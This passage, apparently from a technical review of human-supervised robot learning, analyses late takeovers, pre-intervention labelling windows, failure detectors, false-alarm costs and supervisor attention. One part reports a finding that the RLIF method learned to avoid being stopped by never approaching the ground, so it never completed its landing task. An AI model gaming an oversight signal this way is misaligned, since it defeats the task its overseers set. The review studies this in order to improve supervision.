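Only the first of these papers clearly gives none of the four safety measures. Finding out how common this omission is would require a systematic check of full papers and their appendices. The omission matters because a robot can complete a task and still behave dangerously on the way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a high success rate is not direct evidence of safety.

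*Cortex 2.0* (2026) offers a better way to classify interventions, although its records come from tests, not training. It lists three reasons why a person had to step in: the robot had collided with something, was repeating movements without making progress, or had disturbed the scene so badly that it could not continue. Using the same categories in training would distinguish interventions that prevented danger from those that helped a robot that was merely stuck.

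### What a training log should contain

A paper needs five quantities to show how well supervision worked:

| Quantity | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Errors | Review the recordings and mark every error, including those the supervisor missed |
| Takeovers | Log when each one began and ended, and list emergency stops separately |
| Delays | Measure from the first visible sign of the error to the first effect of the supervisor's command |
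| Late takeovers | Count the takeovers that came after the point of no return |
| Hours watched | Add up the time the supervisor spent watching the learner drive |

Errors and delays take the most work to record. A computer can log a takeover automatically, but someone has to decide when the error first became visible. A reviewer who knows what happened next may see signs that no supervisor could have recognised at the time. Having two reviewers identify that moment independently would at least show how uncertain it is.

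A log should also show whether each takeover helped. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded both the robot's actions and the person's, and found that the person's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

Even a perfect log proves little if the run is short. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of a harmful event, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

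p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound. The same calculation works for events per hour or per kilometre.

| Record with no harmful events | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 km of driving, as in HG-DAgger's test | 3 per km |
| 15 minutes of training | 12 per hour |
| 25 test runs | 12% of runs |
| 105 supervised episodes | 2.9% of episodes |
| 300 errors, all caught in time | 1% of errors |

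The third row applies to one of the best results in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, a policy that put a lemon in a drawer in all 25 attempts. The policy's true failure rate could still be more than one in ten.

It becomes harder to prove that supervision works as the learner improves, because errors become rarer. To show that fewer than 1% of errors lead to late or missed takeovers, a laboratory needs to observe 300 errors, all caught in time. This takes 6 hours of watching at 50 errors an hour, but 150 hours at two an hour. A single late takeover among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the rate of late or missed takeovers to about 1.6%.

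These are minimum figures, because the trials are not independent. A distracted supervisor may miss several errors in a row, and each round of training changes the learner. Results from one attentive person are also weak evidence about other supervisors. Few laboratories will watch a robot for 150 hours to obtain one number, but several could combine their results if they defined and logged these quantities in the same way.

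## What late takeovers do to the learned policy

A supervisor's delays affect the finished policy as well as the training run. If the supervisor always takes over at the last moment, the learner may keep making the same first mistake and rely on the rescue it has learned to perform, like the robot that veers towards a tree in the earlier example.

### Recovery without avoidance

In the earlier example, a car leaves the centre of its lane at 5 m/s with a heading error of 15 degrees. HG-DAgger stores examples only while the supervisor is driving. If the supervisor takes over after 0.2 s, the examples start about 0.3 m from the centre; if after 0.9 s, just before the point of no return, they start 1.2 m from the centre. On the way back the car passes through the positions in between, but it is then pointing towards the centre. With the late takeover, the data therefore contain no example of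 what to do half a metre out while heading for the edge. A learner that copies these examples faithfully could drift out until it reaches a state in the data, swerve back, and drift out again.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the supervisor reacts at once. In its counterexample, the learner starts at a fork. Going right is safe, but going left leads to a bad state, where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates going left again. HG-DAgger's training loss counts only disagreements with the supervisor during takeovers, so a learner that goes left both times has zero loss, the same as one that goes right and never needs help. Training therefore doesn't correct the learner's first choice, and the supervisor has to rescue it every time.

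The counterexample leaves out the ordinary demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with, which would show the learner that it should go right. In practice, the problem affects states that neither the demonstrations nor the takeovers cover, such as those between the first error and the takeover.

Spencer and colleagues compared several methods for teaching a one-tenth-scale car to make a sharp right turn. Their own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also treats the steps just before a takeover as mistakes.

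| Driver | Expert steps needed to stop colliding | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger needed the least help to stop colliding, and its policy kept slightly further from obstacles than EIL's. But the car wove from side to side, with 60% more jerkiness than under EIL. *Learning from Interventions*, the original conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, attributes this to a dataset made up largely of jerky recoveries and concludes that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The weaving fits the drift-and-swerve pattern, but the experiment did not vary the supervisor's delay, and the human expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible.

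### Delayed takeovers in simulated driving

Zhu and colleagues studied delay directly by having people supervise a learner in three simulated driving tasks: a four-lane highway, a roundabout and an unprotected left turn at an intersection. To imitate growing trust, the researchers asked supervisors to tolerate larger errors as the learner improved. This instruction caused some of the delays, and others arose naturally, from slow reactions or from waiting to see whether the car would recover.

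After an intervention, the supervisor rated how far things had gone on a four-level scale:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The learner has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | The learner will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed a lot, or has missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | Only an immediate takeover can prevent failure |
| 4 | The car has already crashed, or the supervisor has control but cannot prevent failure |

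Only level 4 contains late takeovers in the strict sense. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many interventions fell into each level, so the study does not show how often people were late. They also assigned level 4 to failures in extra runs that nobody supervised.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses these ratings to learn a cost for every action in every state. It uses the threshold model described earlier, in which the supervisor takes over once the errors in a recent window add up to more than a threshold. If a supervisor with a threshold of 3 takes over after one segment and a supervisor with a threshold of 2 lets another pass, the first segment must have cost more than 3 and the second at most 2, so the first was worse. A segment that led to a takeover at a threshold of 1 can't be ranked against one that passed at a threshold of 3, because the segment that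 passed could have cost anything up to 3.

Let C(A) be the sum of the learned costs over segment A. The model gives the probability that A is worse than B as

exp(C(A)) / (exp(C(A)) + exp(C(B))),

and training adjusts the costs until these probabilities match the rankings. No single comparison identifies the action that caused a takeover. Over many comparisons, high costs should settle on actions that keep appearing before takeovers and seldom appear elsewhere. A level 4 takeover is a poor demonstration, but it is useful here because the segment before it ranks as worse than every segment without a takeover.

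Rankings alone constrain the costs too loosely, so Zhu and colleagues also add random noise to the supervisor's actions and train the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this step, 99% of Highway runs failed.

Finally, the method trains the policy to minimise

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖² + λ‖θ‖².

Here π(s) is the learner's action in state s, c is the learned cost, a* is the supervisor's action and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The middle term is ordinary imitation and applies only where the supervisor was driving. The cost term applies everywhere, including the unlabelled stretch before a takeover. The last term discourages extreme parameter values.

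On the Highway task, a run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Runs that failed | Distance travelled (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 928 |
| LfDI without the unsupervised runs | 50% | 833 |
| LfDI with imprecise delay ratings | 58% | 706 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| EIL | 100% | 130 |

LfDI loses about a third of its advantage over HG-DAgger without the unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger cannot use. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each rating with the tolerance they had asked for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

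The benefit was smaller on the other tasks. LfDI failed in 24% of Roundabout runs, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At the Intersection the rates were 40% and 45%, and both methods completed the turn about equally often. The Highway task also had more than 2,200 interventions, the most of any experiment.

These results show that a method can learn more from delayed takeovers by accounting for the delay. The driving experiments had no comparison group with prompt takeovers, so they don't show how much harm the delay did.

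### Slow reactions or patience

Zhu and colleagues measured the harm in a separate experiment with Humanoid, a simulated body that has to move without falling over. It is too hard for a person to control, so a trained expert policy played the supervisor. They trained HG-DAgger on three expert datasets of equal size, which differed in the supervisor's average delay:

| Delay | Reward | Termination measure |
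|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

From low to high delay, the reward fell by 20% and the termination measure tripled. Zhu and colleagues don't define that measure for Humanoid. Its values exceed 1, so it can't be a proportion of runs, but it may be a count of falls. With the high-delay data, LfDI reached a reward of 3863 and a termination measure of 3.99. Both results recover about three fifths of the difference between high and low delay.

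This is the most direct evidence that delay harms the policy, but "delay" here means the amount of error the supervisor tolerated. The simulated supervisor added up the squared differences between its own actions and the learner's, and took over when the total passed a threshold. Suppose a small error adds 0.1 per step. A supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over after about 10 steps, and one with a threshold of 3 after about 30. If a large error adds 4 in one step, both take over immediately. A person with slow reactions would also be late for the large error, when lateness does the most damage.

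The experiment therefore mixes slow reactions with deliberate waiting, mostly the latter. People have good reason to wait when a robot may recover by itself, and waiting can also help the robot learn. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which their simulated expert stepped in and found that the learner did best at an intermediate value. It saw too few varied states when the expert intervened too readily, and got too little instruction when the expert hardly ever did. In the drawer-opening study described earlier, the policy that learned from later takeovers succeeded almost twice as often as the one that learned from immediate takeovers.

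These findings are compatible if the best moment to take over depends on the task. A drawer stays where it is while the supervisor waits, but a falling body soon reaches a state from which little useful can be learned. The low-delay supervisor for Humanoid may also have been close to the best threshold. With only three levels of delay, the experiment cannot show whether even earlier takeovers would have done worse.

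In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied delay separately from patience by making a simulated supervisor act a fixed number of steps after its criterion for intervening was met. The supervisor could only stop the robot, and the learner received a penalty of 1 for each stop. They compared RLIF, a reinforcement learning method that tries only to avoid interventions, with their own method, RIFT, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier one learned from demonstrations. RLIF performed worse as the delay grew, while RIFT continued to perform well.

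Pronovost and colleagues explain that a delayed stop makes it harder to tell which action caused it, because the penalty falls on whatever the robot is doing several steps later. RIFT depends less on that signal because the earlier policy already contains some knowledge of the task.

In another experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land under a supervisor who intervened late, stopping it only when it descended too fast close to the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never completed the task, whereas RIFT learned to land.

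The fixed delay is closer to a human reaction time than Zhu's threshold is, but this supervisor never missed an error. Even if the episode ended during the delay, the simulation recorded the intervention on the last step. The supervisor only stopped the robot, so the experiment cannot show how a fixed delay affects learning from corrective actions. Repeating the Humanoid comparison with one threshold and several fixed delays would show this.

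### Marking the steps before a takeover

A simpler way to allow for delay is to distrust the robot's last few actions before each takeover. These form the pre-intervention window.

EIL sorts the data into three groups. The learner's early steps count as good enough, because the supervisor did not intervene. The learner's last steps before the takeover count as bad. The supervisor's steps are actions to imitate. The method learns a score Q, where a higher score is worse, and a boundary B between good and bad. It penalises a good step by the amount that Q exceeds B, and a bad step by the amount that Q falls short of B. During a takeover, the supervisor's action should score lower than every alternative.

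Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps (about 3 m) as bad. They based this number on how far ahead the car planned. The car had usually been planning to enter a bad state for 15 steps before it got there, a period they considered much longer than the expert's reaction time.

The supervisor's first few steps can also start from a bad state, and EIL can mark those states as undesirable while still copying the actions. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same rule for an automated driving function, where states count as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person hands control back.

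*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that trains a robot arm on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own actions. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 s on average to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so they put the last 15 actions before each takeover in a separate class. Without this window, the robot would learn to copy the mistakes that led to each takeover.

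Each class receives the weight

weight = desired share of the training data / actual share.

Liu and colleagues weight the training data so that takeovers count for half of it and the pre-intervention window for none. If takeovers make up 10% of the data, each takeover step counts five times. When they instead treated the window as ordinary robot data, the policy did worse on both simulated tasks.

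Sirius and EIL both used a 15-step window, but for different reasons. Sirius ignores the steps in the window, whereas EIL trains the robot to avoid them. If the window includes sound behaviour by mistake, Sirius loses some data, but EIL teaches the robot to avoid that behaviour. With either method, marking the steps doesn't show the robot what it should have done instead.

Suppose a robot works well for 60 steps, makes its first mistake at step 61, and keeps going wrong until the supervisor takes over after step 80. At Sirius's speed, that is a delay of 2.7 s. The length of the window determines which steps receive the wrong label:

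| Window | Faulty steps treated as good | Sound steps treated as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 (61–70) | 0 |
| 15 steps | 5 (61–65) | 0 |
| 20 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 30 steps | 0 | 10 (51–60) |

The shorter windows miss the start of the error, which is the part the learner most needs to unlearn. The 30-step window penalises behaviour from before the error. Even the 20-step window is right only if every action in it was wrong. If the robot made one bad move at step 61 and then tried to correct it, the window penalises those attempts too.

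A fixed window also cannot fit every takeover. Liu and colleagues report an average delay but not its spread. If the delays are lognormal with a mean of 2 s and a log standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculations, 40% are longer than 2 s. In those cases, the start of the error falls outside the window and the robot learns to copy it. A window that covered 95% of the delays would have to last 4 s, or 30 actions, and would discard more than 2 s of sound behaviour in the typical takeover. The 2 s average also comes from an experiment with only one operator per task.

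Spencer and colleagues say that a badly chosen window for bad states gradually reduces EIL's performance to about the level of HG-DAgger's. In Zhu's experiments, EIL did much worse than HG-DAgger on two tasks. It failed in every Highway run and earned a reward of only 2433 on Humanoid, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger. But on the Roundabout, it failed less often than HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues had tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. EIL did poorly when they marked all 30 steps as bad, and also when they marked everything outside the window as good. They finally marked as good only the steps more than 30 steps before a takeover. They attribute EIL's poor results to its treating states that did not lead to an intervention as good, which is a mistake when the supervisor is slow.

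Korkmaz and Bıyık's method could have a similar weakness, because it also learns from steps where the supervisor did not intervene. Its effort term keeps it from treating every such step as full approval, but it has no term for reaction time, so it could count a slow response as tolerance.

### The doubt threshold in HG-DAgger

Slow takeovers could also make HG-DAgger's doubt threshold too lenient, because the computer records doubt only when the supervisor takes control. Kelly and colleagues do not report the supervisor's delays, so the size and even the direction of this bias can only be inferred.

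Suppose doubt is 1 when an error becomes visible and doubles every second as the car drifts. If the supervisor takes over after 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4 s in four cases, the doubts at takeover are 1.4, 1.4, 2 and 16. The threshold would be their average, 5.2, which the car reaches after 2.4 s. The one slow takeover therefore makes more than two seconds of drift count as safe. The median is 1.7, which the car reaches after 0.8 s.

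Kelly and colleagues use the last quarter of the takeovers because the policies running then most resemble the finished one. But the supervisor may also be slowest then, after watching the longest and seeing the fewest errors. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a later system could hand control to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds the threshold. In the example, that controller would step in after 2.4 s, even though the supervisor took over within 1 s in three cases out of four.

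The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because doubt is high where training data are sparse. After several rounds of slow takeovers, the learner has many examples from near the edge of the road and few from the drift towards it. Doubt could then be lower at the edge than during the drift, so a threshold based on takeovers at the edge would be too strict for the drift.

In Kelly's tests, the threshold was close to the best possible value across 40 random obstacle layouts, but this does not rule out a bias caused by delay. The tests checked how well the threshold separated free space from obstacles and off-road areas, so a position just in front of an obstacle counted as safe even if the car could no longer stop. A delayed takeover would wrongly add such positions to the safe set.

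One remedy would be to review the recordings, find when each error first became visible, and use the doubt at that moment instead.

### Correcting ahead and going back

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* applies each correction to states the learner has not yet reached. When the supervisor takes over, the method predicts the next L states the learner would have visited if it had repeated its last action. For each state, it records the supervisor's action as better than the learner's.

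Choosing L involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing the length of a pre-intervention window. If L is too small, the corrections don't reach the dangerous states, but if it is too large, the method recommends the supervisor's action where it is no longer right. For example, a sharp turn that avoids an obstacle now might take the car off the road if made two seconds later. The paper's theorem bounds how far the policy can fall short of the supervisor, using one term for how much the predicted states differ from those the learner visits and another for how often the recommended action is wrong.

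Predicting forwards helps most when the supervisor takes over early. A prompt takeover keeps the car out of dangerous states, so the learner has no examples from them, and the predictions fill that gap. After a late takeover, the missing examples are from the time between the first error and the takeover, which forward predictions do not cover.

Rewinding the robot, as the developers of the robot hand do, can supply them. Someone still has to decide how far back to go. Rewinding too far is the less harmful mistake, because it only makes the operator repeat some work that the robot was already doing well, while rewinding too little leaves the first error uncorrected.

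When rewinding is impossible, a supervisor could label the drift afterwards from a recording, much as an expert does in DAgger. But the supervisor would lose the feedback from the car that HG-DAgger was designed to preserve.

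## Tests of ways to give the supervisor more time

To reduce late takeovers, a laboratory can lengthen the time available, shorten the supervisor's delay, or have a machine act when the person doesn't. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but they have mostly counted finished tasks, measured workload, or scored alarms against recordings, rather than counting late takeovers.

### Slower motion, wider clearances and softer contact

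In the earlier example with a median delay of 1 s, 8% of takeovers are late when the supervisor has 2 s to take over. Halving the robot's speed doubles that time to 4 s, and the late share drops to 0.3% if the supervisor responds as fast as before. If the delays also double, the late share stays at 8%, because it depends only on the ratio of available time to delay. Mole's drivers responded later when they had more time, so a laboratory can't assume that slowing the robot leaves the supervisor's delay unchanged. To find out, it would need to run the same errors at two speeds and count the late takeovers.

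Slowing the robot down also makes the task take longer. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a robot arm that carries loose objects on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed. One run should have taken 1.2 s, but the object fell off after about 0.86 s. Slowing the whole movement enough to keep the object on the tray would have made it last at least 1.8 s. Making a movement last 1.5 times as long cuts its accelerations to 44% of their original values, so friction can more easily hold the object in place. In this task, slowing down prevents the error itself, so the supervisor's reactions hardly matter.

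Extra clearance of d metres adds d/v seconds at speed v. Moving an obstacle 10 cm further from an arm that travels at 25 cm/s adds 0.4 s, and so does half a metre of extra road for the car drifting at 15 degrees. When the task requires contact, softness can add time instead. Suppose an arm presses on a surface at 5 cm/s, the force rises by 10 N per millimetre, and damage begins at 50 N. The arm reaches that limit in 0.1 s. A pad that lowers the rise to 1 N per millimetre extends this to 1 s, though it has to compress by 5 cm. One second is enough for a quick stop but too short for many takeovers. These gains follow from mechanics, and their effect on late takeovers depends on how supervisors respond to them.

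### A hand on the control and a faster link

Keeping a hand on the control removes the reach, which took 0.11 to 0.17 s in Collins's experiment. Taking 0.15 s off every delay in the earlier example would lower the share of late takeovers from 8.3% to 6.3%. A remote link that adds 0.3 s to the original delays would raise the share to 14%, and replacing it with a link that adds only 0.1 s would lower it to 10%.

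These calculations assume that the person has noticed the error and decided to act. That assumption failed in the Volvo experiments, where holding the wheel made no clear difference to crashes.

### How early failure detectors fire

An alarm can help a person notice an error sooner, or prompt a response before anything looks wrong. The lead time, from the alarm to the point of no return, has to exceed the person's response time. Safety drivers in California took an average of 0.84 s to respond to an alert, the operator in the Sirius study took about 2 s to respond to an error, and drivers in takeover experiments took an average of 2.72 s. A lead time of 3 s would therefore be enough for the average person but too short for the slowest.

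Many recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, attached a small network to the internal layers of such models. The network computes a failure score each time the policy chooses actions, which was every 0.4 s in one of their simulated benchmarks. From each failed run, they used only the part before the failure for training, so that the network would learn what leads to a failure rather than what a failed run looks like.

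The main measure is the share of failures that the detector flags by the time the mistake becomes apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On unfamiliar tasks, this average was 39% to 48% in simulation and 26% on a real robot. A detector that flagged failures early no more often than it flagged successes would score 20%, so the real-robot result is only slightly better than chance. An alarm raised just as the mistake becomes apparent still counts, so the measure doesn't show whether a person would have had time to act.

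Papers on other detectors also report timing in ways that are hard to compare with human delays. *ReAP* (2026) reports the average lead before the start of a failure as a fraction of the run's length. A failed run in its tests lasted 535 frames, so at 20 frames per second a lead of 1% would be 0.27 s, and a lead of 2 s would be 7.5%. The average covers only the failures the detector caught. One rival detector had a longer average lead but caught only a limited share of failures.

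*Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures detection time from the start of the run, which doesn't show how much time remains. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a single score that trades accuracy against earliness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), written by the developers of an older monitor called Sentinel, states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. Such an alarm could still alert a supervisor who was looking away.

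Precautions against false alarms reduce lead time. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for several frames, three in one example. If a detector produced a score every 0.4 s, waiting for three high scores in a row would delay the alarm by 0.8 s, about as long as a safety driver's whole response.

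*PREFAIL* comes closest to measuring lead time directly. Shangguan and colleagues looked for the last moment at which an emergency stop could keep the object on the tray. They replayed each run with stops at different times, trying an earlier stop if the object still fell and a later one if it didn't. They did this in simulation and on the real robot, where about 94% of the detector's alarms were both correct and early enough for a stop.

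However, Shangguan and colleagues wanted the detector to fire as late as it safely could, to avoid stopping the robot needlessly. On average, it fired 93% of the way to the last useful moment. If that moment came 0.8 s into a run, the alarm would leave about 0.05 s to stop the arm. A machine can do that, but the fastest average human response in the stop-button experiments was 0.25 s.

Some apparently good failure detectors may mostly be measuring how long a run has lasted. Successful runs usually end when the robot finishes, while failed runs continue until a time limit, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed time can separate them without any sensors. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed-time alarm with an existing detector on five tasks. On balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm, the fixed-time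 alarm matched or beat the detector on four tasks, scoring 0.97 against 0.71 on one. On a measure that rewards early alarms, the fixed-time alarm was never significantly better than the detector.

In a further test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that it is still not established whether the alarms give useful early warning or whether acting on them helps.

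In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can still recover when the alarm sounds. They saved the simulation's state throughout each run, then restarted it many times from each saved state. The robot either carried on or first made a fixed recovery movement, backing away and releasing the object if necessary. They called a state recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of success from it.

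In 14 of one policy's 66 failures, there was a state from which the robot could have recovered by carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery movement. In those 34 failures, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 of 220. An alarm based on lack of progress fired at step 133 on average, usually too late for this recovery movement. A person might be able to rescue the robot later than a fixed movement can, so these figures don't show when a human takeover would be too late.

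### What false alarms cost

The lack-of-progress alarm caught 87.9% of failures and also fired in 7.25% of successful runs. If p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

In the simulated test, 13.7% of runs failed. The table shows how the same alarm would perform over 1,000 runs if failures became rarer and its two rates stayed the same.

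| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 121 | 63 | 17 | 66% |
| 1% | 9 | 72 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 72 | 0.1 | 1% |

When one run in a hundred fails, a supervisor who takes over at every alarm makes about eight needless takeovers for each real failure. Responding to every alarm is then worthwhile only if missing a failure is more than eight times as bad as a needless takeover. When one run in a thousand fails, missing a failure has to be more than 80 times as bad. The supervisor also learns that most alarms are false, which could make them slower to respond to later ones.

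Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest affordable false-alarm rate when each alarm makes the robot stop and start again:

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · (saving per failure caught) / (cost per false alarm).

They assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful run. Stopping a failing run early reduced the total penalty by 0.09 on average, while a needless stop added 1.24. The alarm was therefore worth using only if its false-alarm rate was below 1.0%, and the actual rate was seven times as high. Even for a detector that identified every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% on the two main sets of tests. If only 1% of runs failed, the limit for the real alarm would drop below 0.1%.

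These simulated failures only wasted time. Suppose instead that 1% of runs fail, each failure causes damage equivalent to 10 resets, and the alarm comes early enough to prevent it. The acceptable false-alarm rate then rises to about 7.7%, slightly above the alarm's actual rate. Frequent false alarms can therefore be acceptable when failures cause serious damage, but only if the alarm gives enough warning to prevent it.

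Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no convincing cost reduction from any detector with the two stronger policies. With deliberately weakened policies, one detector reduced costs in three of six evaluations, and the largest reduction came where 34% of runs failed. Alarms therefore seem easiest to justify early in training, when frequent errors already keep the supervisor alert.

### Robots that ask for help

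Robot gating uses the alarm to hand control to the person. In an early user study, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had ten people each supervise three simulated robots threading a ring over a peg. Under human gating, participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Under three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. Each session lasted 350 steps.

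| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (human gating) | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than under human gating, and participants also had time for the game. The other two robot-gated methods did no better than human gating, so the benefit came from ThriftyDAgger's criteria for requesting help. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and Hoque and colleagues suggest that this made human gating difficult.

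The study measured completed tasks, not late takeovers. Once a person had control, the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so no simulated time passed while they decided what to do, whereas a glass slipping from a real robot's grip would keep slipping.

Human gating was more reliable than robot gating when an expert supervised a single robot to train it. Across two simulated tasks and one with a real surgical robot, 227 of 228 training attempts succeeded under human gating, compared with 206 of 227 under ThriftyDAgger. A person giving one robot full attention may catch problems that the robot doesn't detect. The advantage of robot gating is clearer when one person supervises several robots.

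In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the earlier tunnel experiment to train a robot to time its requests for help. The robot learned to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects the robot had detected.

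Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order. One session had no alerts. In another, an alert appeared when the robot had barely moved for 12 s or had covered no new ground for 10 s. In the third, the robot used its learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
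| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 19% more ground with learned requests than with no alerts, and participants reported less workload. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant. Recovery time was also measured from the alert, not from when the robot got into trouble, so it can't show whether requests reached people before they would have noticed the problem themselves. A stuck robot usually stays stuck, so a slow response reduces its time to explore. The results therefore don't show that learned requests led to fewer late takeovers.

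### When people rely on requests

An obvious objection to alarms is that people who expect one will stop watching, and then miss the errors that the machine doesn't announce. Suppose that a detector catches a share d of errors early enough, and that the person always responds in time to its alarms. If the person misses a share m of the remaining errors, the total share missed is (1 − d) · m. Without the detector, the person would miss a share w of all errors. The detector reduces missed errors only if

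m < w / (1 − d).

If d is 87.9% and w is 6%, which is roughly the miss rate late in Mishler and Chen's experiment, the limit is 50%. A person who stopped watching completely would miss all the unannounced errors, or 12% of all errors, which is twice as many as without the detector. If w is above 12%, the detector helps even if the person stops watching.

Some evidence supports the objection. Participants in the Spot study said alerts reduced their need to monitor the robot continuously and were most useful when they were busy with the other task. In Hoque's study, participants were told not to watch until they heard the chime. The lower success rate during ThriftyDAgger training also suggests that some failures went unannounced.

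There is some evidence against this objection. The Spot robot explored more ground with learned requests even though the supervisors had another task, and alerts did not significantly increase trust in the robot. In driving experiments, people also took over sooner with a request than without one. But the car announced those failures, and the objection is about failures that come without an alert. Jiang and colleagues note that their logs don't support reliable comparisons of alerts and recovery by type of failure. A direct test would withhold some alerts and count how often people still caught the error.

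### Keeping the supervisor involved

Other measures are meant to maintain attention without relying on an alarm. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) divides proposals into six groups. Designers can avoid giving people the supervising role, give them less of it, or share control with them so that they feel more involved. Designers can also train, select or reward supervisors, design displays around how people think, or tie information more closely to the situation on the road.

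Cabrall and colleagues classified the recommendations of 34 publications, only two of which concerned cars. The most common recommendations were to reduce the supervising role, support people's thinking and use the surroundings. The least common was to avoid the role. The counts don't measure whether these recommendations work, and the three people who classified the publications agreed only modestly.

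Some of the experiments they review did test active involvement. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily returned control to the operators of an automated system, who then monitored it better than operators with uninterrupted automation. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 s. Shorter cycles improved performance but increased workload. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that people in a driving simulator controlled the car better when it returned control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had looked away for too long.

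Scheduled turns at the controls would suit human-gated training, because the learner can use the person's actions as demonstrations. The log would have to mark these turns as planned. Otherwise, a method such as EIL, which treats the steps before a takeover as mistakes, would teach the robot to avoid good behaviour.

Another option is to share control continuously. In a simulator, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) let drivers feel the automation's suggestions as forces on the steering wheel, which improved safety performance and reduced variation in steering. These involvement experiments measured monitoring, performance or vehicle control, so they support the idea that involvement helps but do not show how many late takeovers it would prevent on a learning robot.

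Attention checks in cars have often tested whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Cabrall and colleagues describe the warnings in a Tesla from around 2017, which began with a message on the dashboard. The car beeped 15 s later, and after 30 s it disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down. An inattentive driver could miss a hazard long before the first beep. A camera that follows the driver's gaze is a better check, but the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle would have passed it too.

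The case for breaks and shorter shifts rests mainly on the decline in detection over time. In the experiments on reducing the supervisor's role that Cabrall and colleagues describe, people alternated between manual and automatic control instead of taking breaks or working shorter shifts. Mishler and Chen's results, combined with the earlier assumptions about delay, give a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Without breaks, about 14% of takeovers would be late or missed over a 45-minute watch. If a break every 11 minutes fully restored attention, that share would stay at its starting level of 9.5%.

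This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the whole decline comes from time on task. A break may not help a supervisor who has learned that errors are rare and now wants stronger evidence before acting. A trial could randomly assign supervisors to different break schedules and introduce the same errors in each. It would have to count late and missed takeovers, not just test reaction times after the session.

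### Automatic slowing and stops

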